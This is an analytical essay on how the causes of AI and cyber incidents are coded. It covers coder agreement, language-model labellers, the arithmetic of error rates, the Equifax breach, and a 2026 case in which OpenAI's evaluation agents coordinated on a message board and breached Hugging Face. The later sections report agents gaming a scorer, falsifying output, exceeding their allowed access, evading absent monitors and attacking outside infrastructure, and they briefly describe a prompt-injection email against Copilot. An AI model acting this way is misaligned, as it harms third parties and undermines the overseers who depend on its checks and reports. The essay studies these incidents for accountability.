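Agreement can be much higher on simpler questions. For *AiCEF* (2022), two annotators labelled each of 24,594 terms in texts about cyber incidents as referring to an attacker, an attack, a victim or nothing relevant, with a κ of 0.98. Finding the attacker's name in a sentence is much easier than deciding why the attack succeeded, so this score is weak evidence that coders would agree on causes.

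### Agreement on the causes of AI incidents

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, two coders independently labelled a random sample of 150 child-related AI incidents before discussing them. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, the study's term for the most direct cause. The cause labels are barely reliable enough to support tentative conclusions, so the researchers treat every finding that depends on them as provisional.

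The coders had particular trouble separating violations of contextual norms from failures to comply with rules. For example, a chatbot that Snap put in an app popular with teenagers discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The study gives this as an example of a violation of contextual norms, but someone else could reasonably blame poor governance. The two labels together cover 625 of the 1,331 incidents, so how coders choose between them affects nearly half of the collection.

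The coders also struggled to tell improper use from malicious use. The study groups both under a broader family called misuse, which has 297 incidents, 228 of them malicious. The total for misuse is probably more reliable than the malicious count, because a coder who confuses the two labels still puts the incident in the right family. The researchers don't report how well coders agreed on the families, though, so this is a guess.

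Engineers who studied failures in AI services did better. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), they sorted 156 production incidents into four root causes: infrastructure, model configuration, operations, and the inference engine (the software that runs the model). Two raters first tested draft rules on about a fifth of the incidents, compared their answers, and refined the rules. When the team later relabelled 31 incidents, about 90% of the labels matched the originals and κ was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). The engineers probably had much better technical evidence than a news story provides. They also didn't have to judge whether somebody meant to cause harm.

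*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a κ of 1.00. Its author and a machine-learning engineer at Meta agreed on all 20 incidents they both labelled. With so few incidents, the result is compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 14%.

The two coders also agreed on a choice that other people would dispute. In two of the incidents, a model had made up legal advice or citations. The author identifies hallucination as the mechanism, but both coders labelled the cases as legal liability, which is a consequence. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) codes similar court cases as hallucination and also as improper use, because the user should have checked the model's output. Anyone who combined the two datasets would find different causes for the same kind of event, even if the coders within each project agreed perfectly.

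Li and colleagues studied 499 incidents involving generative AI. Two of the researchers trained together on a random 10% of the incidents, coded the rest independently and settled every disagreement by discussion. Their methods section gives no agreement figure, so readers can't tell how many of the final labels started as disagreements.

That figure would help explain one of Li and colleagues' main findings, that malicious use was the most common failure mode, with 198 cases. Velázquez and colleagues had earlier used language models to classify 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI, and most of the harms they found were non-malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible given how many of their incidents involve deepfakes. But the two projects also used different coders and categories, so some of the difference may come from the coding.

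The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts a harm taxonomy from Georgetown's CSET, which uses individual annotators. The database has a separate page for one annotator's label set, with questions such as whether an AI system was involved and whether the technology can be clearly linked to the harm. The annotator can answer "maybe" when it is hard to tell AI from simpler automated software. If the annotators' labels for the same incidents are available separately, outsiders can calculate kappa themselves. They would have to decide how to treat "maybe", which is closer to "yes" than "no" is. Weighted kappa can count a "maybe" and a "yes" as partial agreement.

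Kumar and colleagues chose not to publish an agreement statistic for AIR because nobody labelled its records independently a second time. A second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels. People tend to accept a label that is already there, so an agreement figure from this check would probably have been too high.

Instead, they tested how much the disputed labels could matter. They had coded the agent as having acted in 380 records, of which 124 (33%) involved realised harm. They then reassigned all the records whose causal role they had flagged as debatable, first to make this share as low as possible and then as high as possible, which gave a range of 27% to 42%. This is a useful check for any database that can't have every record coded twice, but it covers only the doubts that the curators noticed, so mistaken labels that nobody flagged could put the true share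 outside the range.

### Language models as coders

Labelling incidents by hand is slow, and several databases now use language models instead. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes using OpenAI's o3-mini to generate details such as the type of harm, its severity and the people affected. The monitor classifies each event as an incident or a hazard by taking the most common classification among the news articles about it, so if two of an event's three articles are classified as hazards, the event is too.

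The MIT tracker matters more for claims about causes. MIT reports on its incident timeline that the share of incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to humans instead of AI. Both trends depend on a language model's labels. According to the same page, the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled ten incidents, then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus labels. On the causal taxonomy (entity, intent and timing), all eight models that MIT tested matched the consensus more often than the two reviewers had matched each other.

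This comparison favours the models. Suppose there are only two possible labels, and the two reviewers and the model each label 80% of incidents correctly, with independent mistakes. The reviewers will agree with each other on 68% of incidents (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If their discussion then always produces the correct answer, the model will match the consensus on 80%. It will look more accurate than the reviewers even though it is no more accurate than either of them.

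Timing also makes the causal labels look easier to assign than they are. MIT combined the matches for all three fields (entity, intent and timing) into one score. In an earlier version of the tracker, MIT classified only 2% of incidents as pre-deployment, so a coder who always answers "post-deployment" will nearly always be right. If a model gets timing right every time but entity and intent right only 70% of the time each, its combined score is 80%. A claim about misuse depends on entity and intent, so those fields need their own scores.

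Ten incidents are also too few to measure agreement precisely. If two coders agree on eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement runs from about 49% to 94%. With 80% agreement on 150 incidents, it would be about 73% to 86%. MIT has 30 causal ratings, three for each incident, but ratings of the same incident aren't independent.

The pilot's reviewers found it hard to agree on the severity of harm, where their weighted κ was only 0.31, and on the level of risk under the EU AI Act, where it was 0.56. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU levels. After MIT added five clarifications to the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' agreement on all five taxonomies. But MIT had developed the clarifications using the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on new ones. MIT plans a larger study and will set aside some human-labelled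 incidents for later checks.

A model could match MIT's reviewers perfectly and still be wrong about a cause, because both may have copied the same mistakes from the incident reports. MIT told its reviewers to use only the reports in the AIID, which records public allegations and does not independently settle every factual claim (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*).

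A larger test supports using models for at least some kinds of labelling. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, two people labelled 300 records that GPT-5-mini had also labelled, without seeing the model's labels or each other's. The labels described how organisations and others responded to an incident, not what caused it. Agreement was higher between the model and each person (pooled κ of 0.84 and 0.88) than between the two people (0.76).

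Despite those averages, the two coders often disagreed on individual records. They could give each record up to five labels, and they chose exactly the same set for only 81 records (27%). Their κ was as low as 0.17 for one label, conflict of interest protections, so anyone making a claim about a particular label needs the score for that label.

The coders also worked from lists of actions that GPT-5-mini had extracted from news articles, not from the articles. In a separate check of 375 extracted statements, another language model judged 13% unfaithful to the source. Most of these had lost a hedge or an attribution. With causes, the same mistake could turn "the company blamed a user" into "a user caused the incident". Two coders reading the extracted version would then agree on misuse, and the error would not lower their kappa.

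In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared incident data with a list of security risks from OWASP, a community of security practitioners. They used three models instead of one to vote on which of 20 risks each incident belonged to, producing 6,639 labelled records. A human reviewer then adjudicated 1,200 incidents, judging each one before seeing the models' votes.

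Precision, the share of incidents with a given label that belong under it, varied widely between labels. It was 93% for prompt injection, where an attacker slips instructions into text that a model reads, but only 13% for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that AI systems use to search text. About seven in eight incidents with that label belonged elsewhere, so an increase in their number could easily be an increase in some other kind of incident.

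Some of the confusion comes from overlapping categories. A deepfake video that spreads political lies can count as misinformation, as weaponised AI or as an attack through images and sound. Adding more models to the vote won't settle which label is right. There is also no precision measurement for the 342 records from a database of AI harms, which read like news stories. The 93% and 13% come from technical security records, and the models could be better or worse at reading news stories.

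Lambros and Wilson adjusted their counts for the errors they had measured, but this kind of adjustment can't recover a label that a classifier never assigns. They report that their classifier never assigned "out of scope", although about 38% of the human-labelled incidents belonged in that category. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the models' consensus labelled 2,394 incidents "out of scope", so it isn't clear which labels the test on the human-labelled incidents used.

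### What coding errors do to a trend

Two numbers describe how accurately a coder identifies a cause. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the chance of correctly labelling a case that has the cause, and *specificity* (Sp) is the chance of correctly labelling a case that lacks it. If p is the true share of incidents with the cause, then:

observed share = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

The formula adds the real cases that the coder finds to the false alarms. Here are three examples for misuse:

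| True share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 17% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 24% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 26% |

With the error rates in the top two rows, a true share that doubles from 10% to 20% appears to rise from 17% to 24%. Constant errors multiply every change in the true share by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.7 here. They can hide much of a real trend, but they can't create one when the true share is flat.

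Changes in coders' error rates can create a false increase. If the true share of misuse stays at 10% while specificity falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the observed share rises from 17% to 26%, which is a larger increase than a real doubling would produce. Specificity has such a large effect because 90 of every 100 incidents aren't misuse, and any of them can be mislabelled as misuse. Even at a specificity of 0.9, only 8 of the 17 incidents labelled as misuse are real cases.

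Someone who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation:

true share = (observed share − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This turns the observed 24% back into 20%. But if specificity has fallen to 0.8 and the analyst still assumes 0.9, the correction turns an observed 26% into 23%. The analyst would report that misuse had more than doubled when it hadn't changed. Coders' accuracy therefore has to be measured again in later years, especially after a change in staff, rules or software.

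Disagreements in opposite directions can also cancel out. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used language models to judge whether incidents involved people relying too much on AI. One of the researchers labelled 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' votes. The models and the researcher each found overreliance in 37% of them, but they disagreed on 22 incidents, 11 in each direction, and κ was only 0.53.

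If the researcher was right every time, the models' sensitivity was about 0.70 and their specificity about 0.83. At those rates, missed cases and false positives cancel out when the true share is 37%, but not at other shares. A true rise from 10% to 60% would appear as one from 23% to 49%. These error rates are rough, because the sample was supposed to contain 50 incidents that the models had unanimously labelled as overreliance, which doesn't fit with a model share of 37%. The researchers say that stronger claims, such as tests for a change at a particular time, would need more validation.

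The same arithmetic applies to the MIT tracker, which at one point labelled 51% of incidents as intentional. If sensitivity was 0.8 and specificity 0.9, the true share would be about 59%. If sensitivity was 0.9 and specificity 0.8, it would be about 44%. A pilot with ten incidents is too small to show which pair of values is closer to the truth, so we can't tell from the tracker whether most reported incidents are intentional.

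The rise in the share of intentional cases is more credible than any single share, because constant error rates would have made the rise look smaller. But the error rates may have changed because the incidents did. MIT reports that systems for generating video, voice or images have accounted for a growing share of reported incidents since 2022, reaching around half. Intent is easy to recognise in a deepfake scam, so the model may now find a larger share of the intentional cases, which would exaggerate the rise. Still, deepfake scams are clearly intentional, so the share of intentional cases among *reported* incidents has probably increased, though by an uncertain amount.

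### Reducing the errors

Written decision rules are the easiest remedy. For example, coders could choose malicious use only if a source describes an intention to cause harm, and improper use otherwise. The rules need to be in the instructions that human and model coders receive. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* gives careful rules for separating similar categories, but they were missing from the instructions for both the model and the human annotators. This may be one reason so few records got identical sets of labels.

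Rules can also make coders agree on a poor answer. If all coders must label made-up legal citations as legal liability, kappa will rise, but the database will no longer show that a model hallucinated. Li and colleagues let coders record both the mechanism and the user's mistake, which preserves that information. It also removes a source of disagreement, because coders don't have to decide which cause is more important.

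Training helps coders find where they read a rule differently. They should practise on incidents that won't be used to measure agreement, since they will agree more on cases they have already discussed than on new ones. Wunder and colleagues' results for experienced CVSS users suggest that training can't fully resolve disagreement caused by the categories themselves.

In adjudication, the coders discuss each disagreement, or a third person decides. This usually catches careless mistakes, but the final label can reflect who argued more confidently. Researchers should calculate agreement before the discussion, as the child-incident study did, and keep the original labels. Lambros and Wilson's order of work would suit a small team like AIR's. The second reviewer could label each record without seeing the first label, then compare the two and make a final decision. This would take longer than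 checking existing labels, but it would produce an agreement figure and a corrected dataset.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends regular audits for misclassification, partly because people classify incidents differently depending on their experience. An audit should sample incidents both with and without the label being checked. Checking only incidents labelled as misuse would find those labelled wrongly, but would miss misuse cases that coders had labelled as something else.

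Language models make it affordable to label every incident, and some are very consistent. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average consistency of 94%, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But a consistent model can still be wrong. If it always treats a police officer's improper search as a software failure, labelling more incidents won't average out the error. Human coders tend to make different mistakes from one another, which show up as disagreement.

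Replacing the model that codes incidents is like replacing the entire coding staff at once. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, April 2025) described the MIT classifier as using the "latest version" of Claude Sonnet, so the coder could change whenever the AI company released a new version. By the time of the 2026 pilot, the tracker was using Claude Sonnet 4, and MIT was planning to relabel the whole AIID with a newly selected model and revised instructions.

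Relabelling every incident with the new model is much better than using it only for new incidents. If the old model had a specificity of 0.9 and the new one 0.8, a series that mixed their labels could show misuse jumping from 17% to 26% in the year of the switch. A full relabelling avoids this break, but it may move the whole series up or down, and older publications will no longer match it. MIT could run both models on the same human-labelled incidents to measure the shift, and publish the old labels alongside the new ones. A change to the instructions needs the same relabelling and comparison, since five clarifications changed the pilot's results for the EU risk levels.

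## Root causes, contributing factors and who decides

Two coders can agree perfectly and still record only what an investigator told them. If the investigator blamed an employee, the coders will record the employee as the cause. A second investigator might have blamed the employee's manager, and both accounts would be factually correct.

The invented billing company from the discussion of VERIS lost its patient records because an employee typed a password into a fake login page and because its server didn't require a second login check. Removing either cause would have stopped that attack. If 100 companies had suffered the same breach, perfect training would have prevented all 100 breaches, and so would a second check. Each cause therefore accounts for 100% of the breaches, and evidence can't show which one was the "root".

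Each cause has earlier causes. The server may have had no second check because nobody had budgeted for one, perhaps because the managers had never heard of such an attack. Investigators have to stop somewhere, and the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in 1990 that they tend to stop at a familiar explanation or at something they know how to fix. Investigators also stop at the limits of their remit. A detective looks for a suspect, and an engineer repairing the server has no reason to examine the company's budget.

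The parties to an incident often have a stake in where the search for causes stops. A company that has lost its customers' data looks better if the attacker was exceptionally skilled. The vendor of the flawed software would rather point to the date it released a fix. To impose a fine, a regulator needs to show that the company broke a duty. Whether an insurer has to pay can also depend on the cause. After the NotPetya malware hit the drug company Merck in 2017, Merck's insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied because Russia was behind the attack. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023.

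### The Equifax breach

Equifax is one of the three large US credit-reporting companies. In September 2017 it announced that intruders had taken personal data on about 143 million people, a figure that later rose to about 148 million. They got in through a website where consumers dispute errors in their credit files. The site used Apache Struts, free software whose maintainers had announced and fixed a flaw in March. The intrusion began in May, and Equifax noticed it at the end of July.

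Richard Smith, who had just stepped down as chief executive, gave the company's account to a House subcommittee in October 2017. He described one human error and one technical error. Someone had failed to pass on the instruction to install the patch, and a scan had then failed to find the unpatched software.

Two official reports in 2018 went further. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, identified four factors in *Actions Taken by Equifax and Federal Agencies in Response to the 2017 Breach*. The House Oversight Committee's majority staff published *The Equifax Data Breach* in December. The table uses GAO's four headings and details from both:

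| Factor | What went wrong | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The mailing list for patch alerts was out of date, and the scan missed the site | The flaw stayed open |
| Detection | A digital certificate had expired, so a monitoring device stopped inspecting encrypted traffic | The intruders went unnoticed for about eleven weeks |
| Segmentation | Little separated the dispute site from the company's other databases | The intruders reached dozens of unrelated databases |
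| Data governance | The company stored some passwords unencrypted and did not limit database queries | The intruders ran about 9,000 queries |

The House staff also looked at how Equifax organised its work. They found that the head of security reported to the legal department instead of the head of IT, and that the company had let more than 300 certificates expire. In 2019, a Senate subcommittee's staff added that an internal audit two years before the breach had found more than 8,500 overdue patches.

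According to the House staff, Equifax dismissed a senior IT official the day before Smith testified, for not forwarding the email about the flaw. More than 400 people had received that email, and nobody had told him to forward it. Dismissing him was a remedy if his lapse was the root cause, but it left the alert mailing list outdated, and intruders could still move from one database to another.

The official reports aren't a perfect standard either. GAO says the certificate had been expired for about ten months, while the House staff say 19. GAO also took its four factors largely from Equifax's own officials and documents, so within a year of Smith's testimony the company itself was giving a much fuller explanation.

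"Human error" applies equally to the official who didn't forward the email, the staff who let the certificate expire, whoever should have updated the mailing list and the executives who left the databases connected. Because it covers all of them, a reader can't learn from it whether the company needed better reminders, a new network or different management. Yet the OECD's common reporting framework includes it as an option, as Sidhu and colleagues note, and Verizon's "human element" category is even broader.

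Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. At Equifax, the unsafe act was leaving the site unpatched, and the outdated mailing list was a precondition. Managers' failure to check that staff had installed urgent patches would count as unsafe supervision, and the split between security and IT as an organisational influence. An analyst can fill in all four levels without deciding which was the root cause.

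### Who did it and why it was possible

People use "attribution" both for identifying an attacker and for explaining why an attack worked. These are separate questions, and the evidence for them can arrive years apart.

GAO and the House staff published their explanations of the Equifax breach in 2018. The US Justice Department did not announce charges against four members of the Chinese military until February 2020, 29 months after the company disclosed the breach. The charges did not change GAO's four factors, since the certificate would have expired whoever the attacker was.

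When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, the public learned who was responsible before it learned why the breach had happened. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three days later, AI executives were still demanding to know why it had happened, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published its explanation on 26 August, 36 days after admitting responsibility.

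Even the account of who was involved changed during that time. Early accounts described one or two agents, but an outside review found roughly 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). An editor creating a database entry in late July could have named OpenAI with confidence, but would have had to enter "unknown" for nearly everything else about the cause.

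### Three kinds of factor in agent incidents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt the aviation approach to AI agents. They treat an incident as the end of a chain. Choices made in building the agent and conditions in its surroundings lead to an error in how it handles a task, and the error leads to the incident. For each link, they list the records an investigator would need:

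| Type of factor | Where to look | Example | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (system prompt), and the code that connects the model to its tools (scaffolding) | A changed system prompt made xAI's Grok raise South African politics in unrelated conversations | System prompts, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, change logs |
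| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available | A customer-service agent gives generic advice because a limit on requests keeps it from reading the order history | User prompts, web pages and other outside content, tool versions, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive error | Observation, understanding, decision-making and carrying out actions | A coding agent overlooks existing code and plans to write a duplicate | Reasoning traces, responses and actions |

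Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for flaws that show up in an agent's output or behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do. Reasoning traces (the text a model generates while working through a problem) and the record of the agent's actions can both help with all three types of factor.

The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot through a crafted email shows which causes an outsider can and can't identify without these records. Ezell and colleagues can name a system factor, because Copilot's scaffolding didn't block the malicious input or the harmful output, and a contextual factor, because the attacker's email was in an inbox that Copilot could read. But they can't tell whether the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's own or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those two errors may well need different training to fix. An investigator would need the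 activity logs and reasoning traces to tell which error occurred, and documentation of the defences before and after the patch to judge Microsoft's repair.

Even complete access to a system doesn't guarantee that investigators will find the cause of an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had its own training records, but could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. Reasoning traces may not reveal the cause either, because the reasoning a model writes down isn't always the reasoning that produced its answer.

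The records may also be gone before anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. If a harm takes two months to surface, logs kept for the default 30 days will be gone before the investigation starts. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer when an agent handles money or has access to users' accounts.

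They admit that the categories overlap. A badly specified reward could count as a system factor, because it is part of training, or as a contextual one, because it expresses the task. They advise using whichever category points to a remedy. That is practical for an engineer, but in a database, two coders with different remedies in mind would label the same incident differently.

The framework also has no separate category for management. The aviation scheme has two levels for supervision and organisation, whereas all three of Ezell and colleagues' categories stay close to the agent. A person's decision to ignore a warning about an agent is part of the causal chain, but an analyst would have to fit it under system factors or add a category.

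### A likely cause first, root causes later

The European Commission's solution is to ask about the cause more than once. In September 2025 it published a draft form for providers of high-risk AI systems, alongside *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). According to Sidhu and colleagues, a provider first answers "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?". The provider can leave definitive root causes until the final report.

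The draft form, *Reporting Template* (2025), calls for the final report to include the provider's evaluation of possible "root causes /causative factors". The plural lets a provider list several causes, such as an outdated mailing list and an expired certificate, without ranking them. The provider can also conclude that the incident wasn't reportable after all, and explain why. In either case the company investigates itself, and the form states that submitting it doesn't amount to a conclusion that the contents are complete or accurate.

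On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a separate form for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A draft of the EU's code of practice for these developers called for a root cause analysis and the chain of events, as far as the developer could reconstruct it. But Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not yet described how to conduct such an analysis or what information to base it on.

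Under the OECD's framework, reporters instead use detailed categories from the outset. They choose whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. This makes records easier to compare, but it means people classify the cause when they know least about it. Someone who has to fill in a form within days may well choose "human error" because it is one of the options.

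With staged reporting, people may read only the first account of the cause. Database maintainers who copy the likely cause from an early report need to label it as provisional and check it against the final report later.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI reports that the agents obtained limited private data and that its own customers' data was unaffected. The main model was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. GPT-5.6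 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's shorter summary under the same title (2026).

The evidence supports at least four separate factors:

| Factor | What happened | Source | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Agents cheated, kept going when stuck, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another | OpenAI, METR | Yes, for 7–13 July |
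| The tasks | Some had no known solution | OpenAI, METR | Partly |
| The evaluation's safeguards | Protections that OpenAI uses in its products, and monitors that read models' reasoning, were not running | OpenAI | None published |
| Organisational decisions | Staff let testing continue after a warning and restarted it after an outage | OpenAI | None published |

The two investigations differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many already had a way to produce the right answers but wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's account includes this mistake too, so the accounts differ partly in emphasis. The difference still affects the remedy, because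 hiding the solutions better would do little about agents that already have the answers and are trying to deceive the scorer.

OpenAI found that cheating of this kind had increased during training, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. Training therefore made such behaviour more likely, but some agents read the message board, described the activity there as unethical and refused to join the attack.

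The tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47). Difficulty alone could produce some of this gap, because agents work longer on hard tasks and have more time to find the board. But METR's reading of the transcripts suggests that agents usually turned to cheating after receiving a task they couldn't complete legitimately.

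OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them. In a test after the incident, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, though OpenAI's technical report calls similar experiments preliminary. The missing monitors are harder to justify as part of the test, since a monitor that only alerts staff needn't reduce a model's measured ability. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved its monitors for the investigation using what it had learned from this incident. If the current system includes those improvements, the estimate overstates what monitoring could have achieved in July.

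The organisational decisions begin weeks before the attack. The technical report gives this sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using such a board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
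- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it, blocked the weaknesses it had identified and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents set up a new message board. The breach of Hugging Face followed within days.

The leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or understand its significance when they dealt with the outage. As with Equifax's patch alert, the warning existed inside the company but hadn't reached the people who needed to act on it. The decisions may also have shaped the main research model, which was in training while the earlier message board was available. Stopping that activity in May might have given the model fewer chances to learn it.

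OpenAI's account doesn't give these factors equal prominence throughout. In its section on alignment, the technical report attributes the models' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. None of these is a decision by a person. Other parts of the report cover the missed warnings, and OpenAI's blog post acknowledges that weaknesses in escalation contributed. A coder who copied only the alignment section's list into a database's cause field would omit both.

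ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, chief executive of the victim, Hugging Face, wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. That reasonably describes what such models can now do, but it draws attention to the technology and away from the decision to restart the tests on 7 July.

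### Independent investigation

The public has only OpenAI's account of two of the four factors. METR's agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the earlier episodes in training, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but as one of several outside experts assisting its lawyers.

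Investigators with wider powers can find much more. Richards and colleagues cite Carl Macrae's study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, ranging from the technology to the organisation and its culture. He could do so because public bodies had investigated the crash and published their findings.

GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious AI incidents and near misses, and specifying which data developers must preserve. The EU's rules don't require outside investigations, or require developers to routinely share lessons with each other. METR had made its own proposal on 28 July, before its staff first visited OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open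 the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

One objection is that this takes time. METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because its first two drafts exposed gaps in the data. It used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and there was so much material that it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. By then, a company may have replaced the model, and other developers may have repeated the mistake. Staged reporting helps because an early account of the likely cause can be shared while the investigation continues.

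Confidentiality is a harder problem. Logs can contain personal data, trade secrets and working attack methods. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the basic terms of the engagement, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers have to take METR's word for this instead of OpenAI's. Ezell and colleagues suggest sharing the full data through confidential channels and releasing part of it publicly, but they warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse what they receive.

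The evidence can be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified some output in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only in small tests that were easy to notice. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records. An outside investigator needs enough access to find out, which is a reason to preserve several independent logs rather than rely on a prepared selection of transcripts.

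The most serious objection is that the fear of lawsuits that discourages reporting also makes employees less candid with investigators, and that companies that can refuse an investigation may do so after seeing a rival embarrassed. METR says in a footnote that it knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but the footnote shows that an investigator who depends on invitations has a reason to be lenient.

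A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for this, objecting to its restrictive terms. The commenter wanted access and editorial independence like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has when it investigates US air crashes, imposed by law if necessary. Compulsory investigations would remove the worry about future invitations, because a company couldn't withhold one.

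They wouldn't make employees more candid by themselves, so legal protection would also be needed. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but that doesn't keep the report's contents out of a lawsuit. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours for early and candid reports. US aviation law goes further and bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, though claimants can still gather their own evidence.

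For an incident this serious, the case for a compulsory investigation is stronger than the objections. Delay and confidentiality already affected the voluntary investigation, and METR's footnote shows that concern about future cooperation did too. An investigator with legal powers could also have asked the on-call staff why they let the run continue on 27 June, which METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover.

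## When the cause is not disclosed

Most breaches in the United States now have no public account of their causes, unlike the Equifax and Hugging Face breaches, which each have more than one. The Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC) found that only 24% of the notices it tracked in the first half of 2026 gave an *attack vector*, meaning the method an attacker used, such as phishing, or the kind of error that exposed the data. A notice here is the public announcement of a compromise, not one of the millions of letters to individual victims.

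The figures below for years up to 2024 come from the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2024 Data Breach Report* (2025), and those for 2025 come from the center's January 2026 announcement. The exact count for 2026 comes from The HIPAA Journal's *Report Shows Surge in Malicious Insider Incidents; Mega Data Breaches* (2026).

| Period | Compromises | Notices without an attack vector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
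| 2020 | 1,107 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 2021 | 1,859 | 122 | 7% |
| 2022 | 1,798 | 720 | 40% |
| 2023 | 3,202 | 1,450 | 45% |
| 2024 | 3,158 | 2,065 | 65% |
| 2025 | 3,322 | 2,324 | 70% |
| First half of 2026 | 1,803 | 1,378 | 76% |

The first two rows are doubtful. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2021 Data Breach Report* (2022) gives 607 notices without a root cause for 2021, not 122, and CPO Magazine gives 209 for 2020, not 2. Each higher figure is the sum of the rows for unspecified and unknown causes in the *Data Breach Report*.

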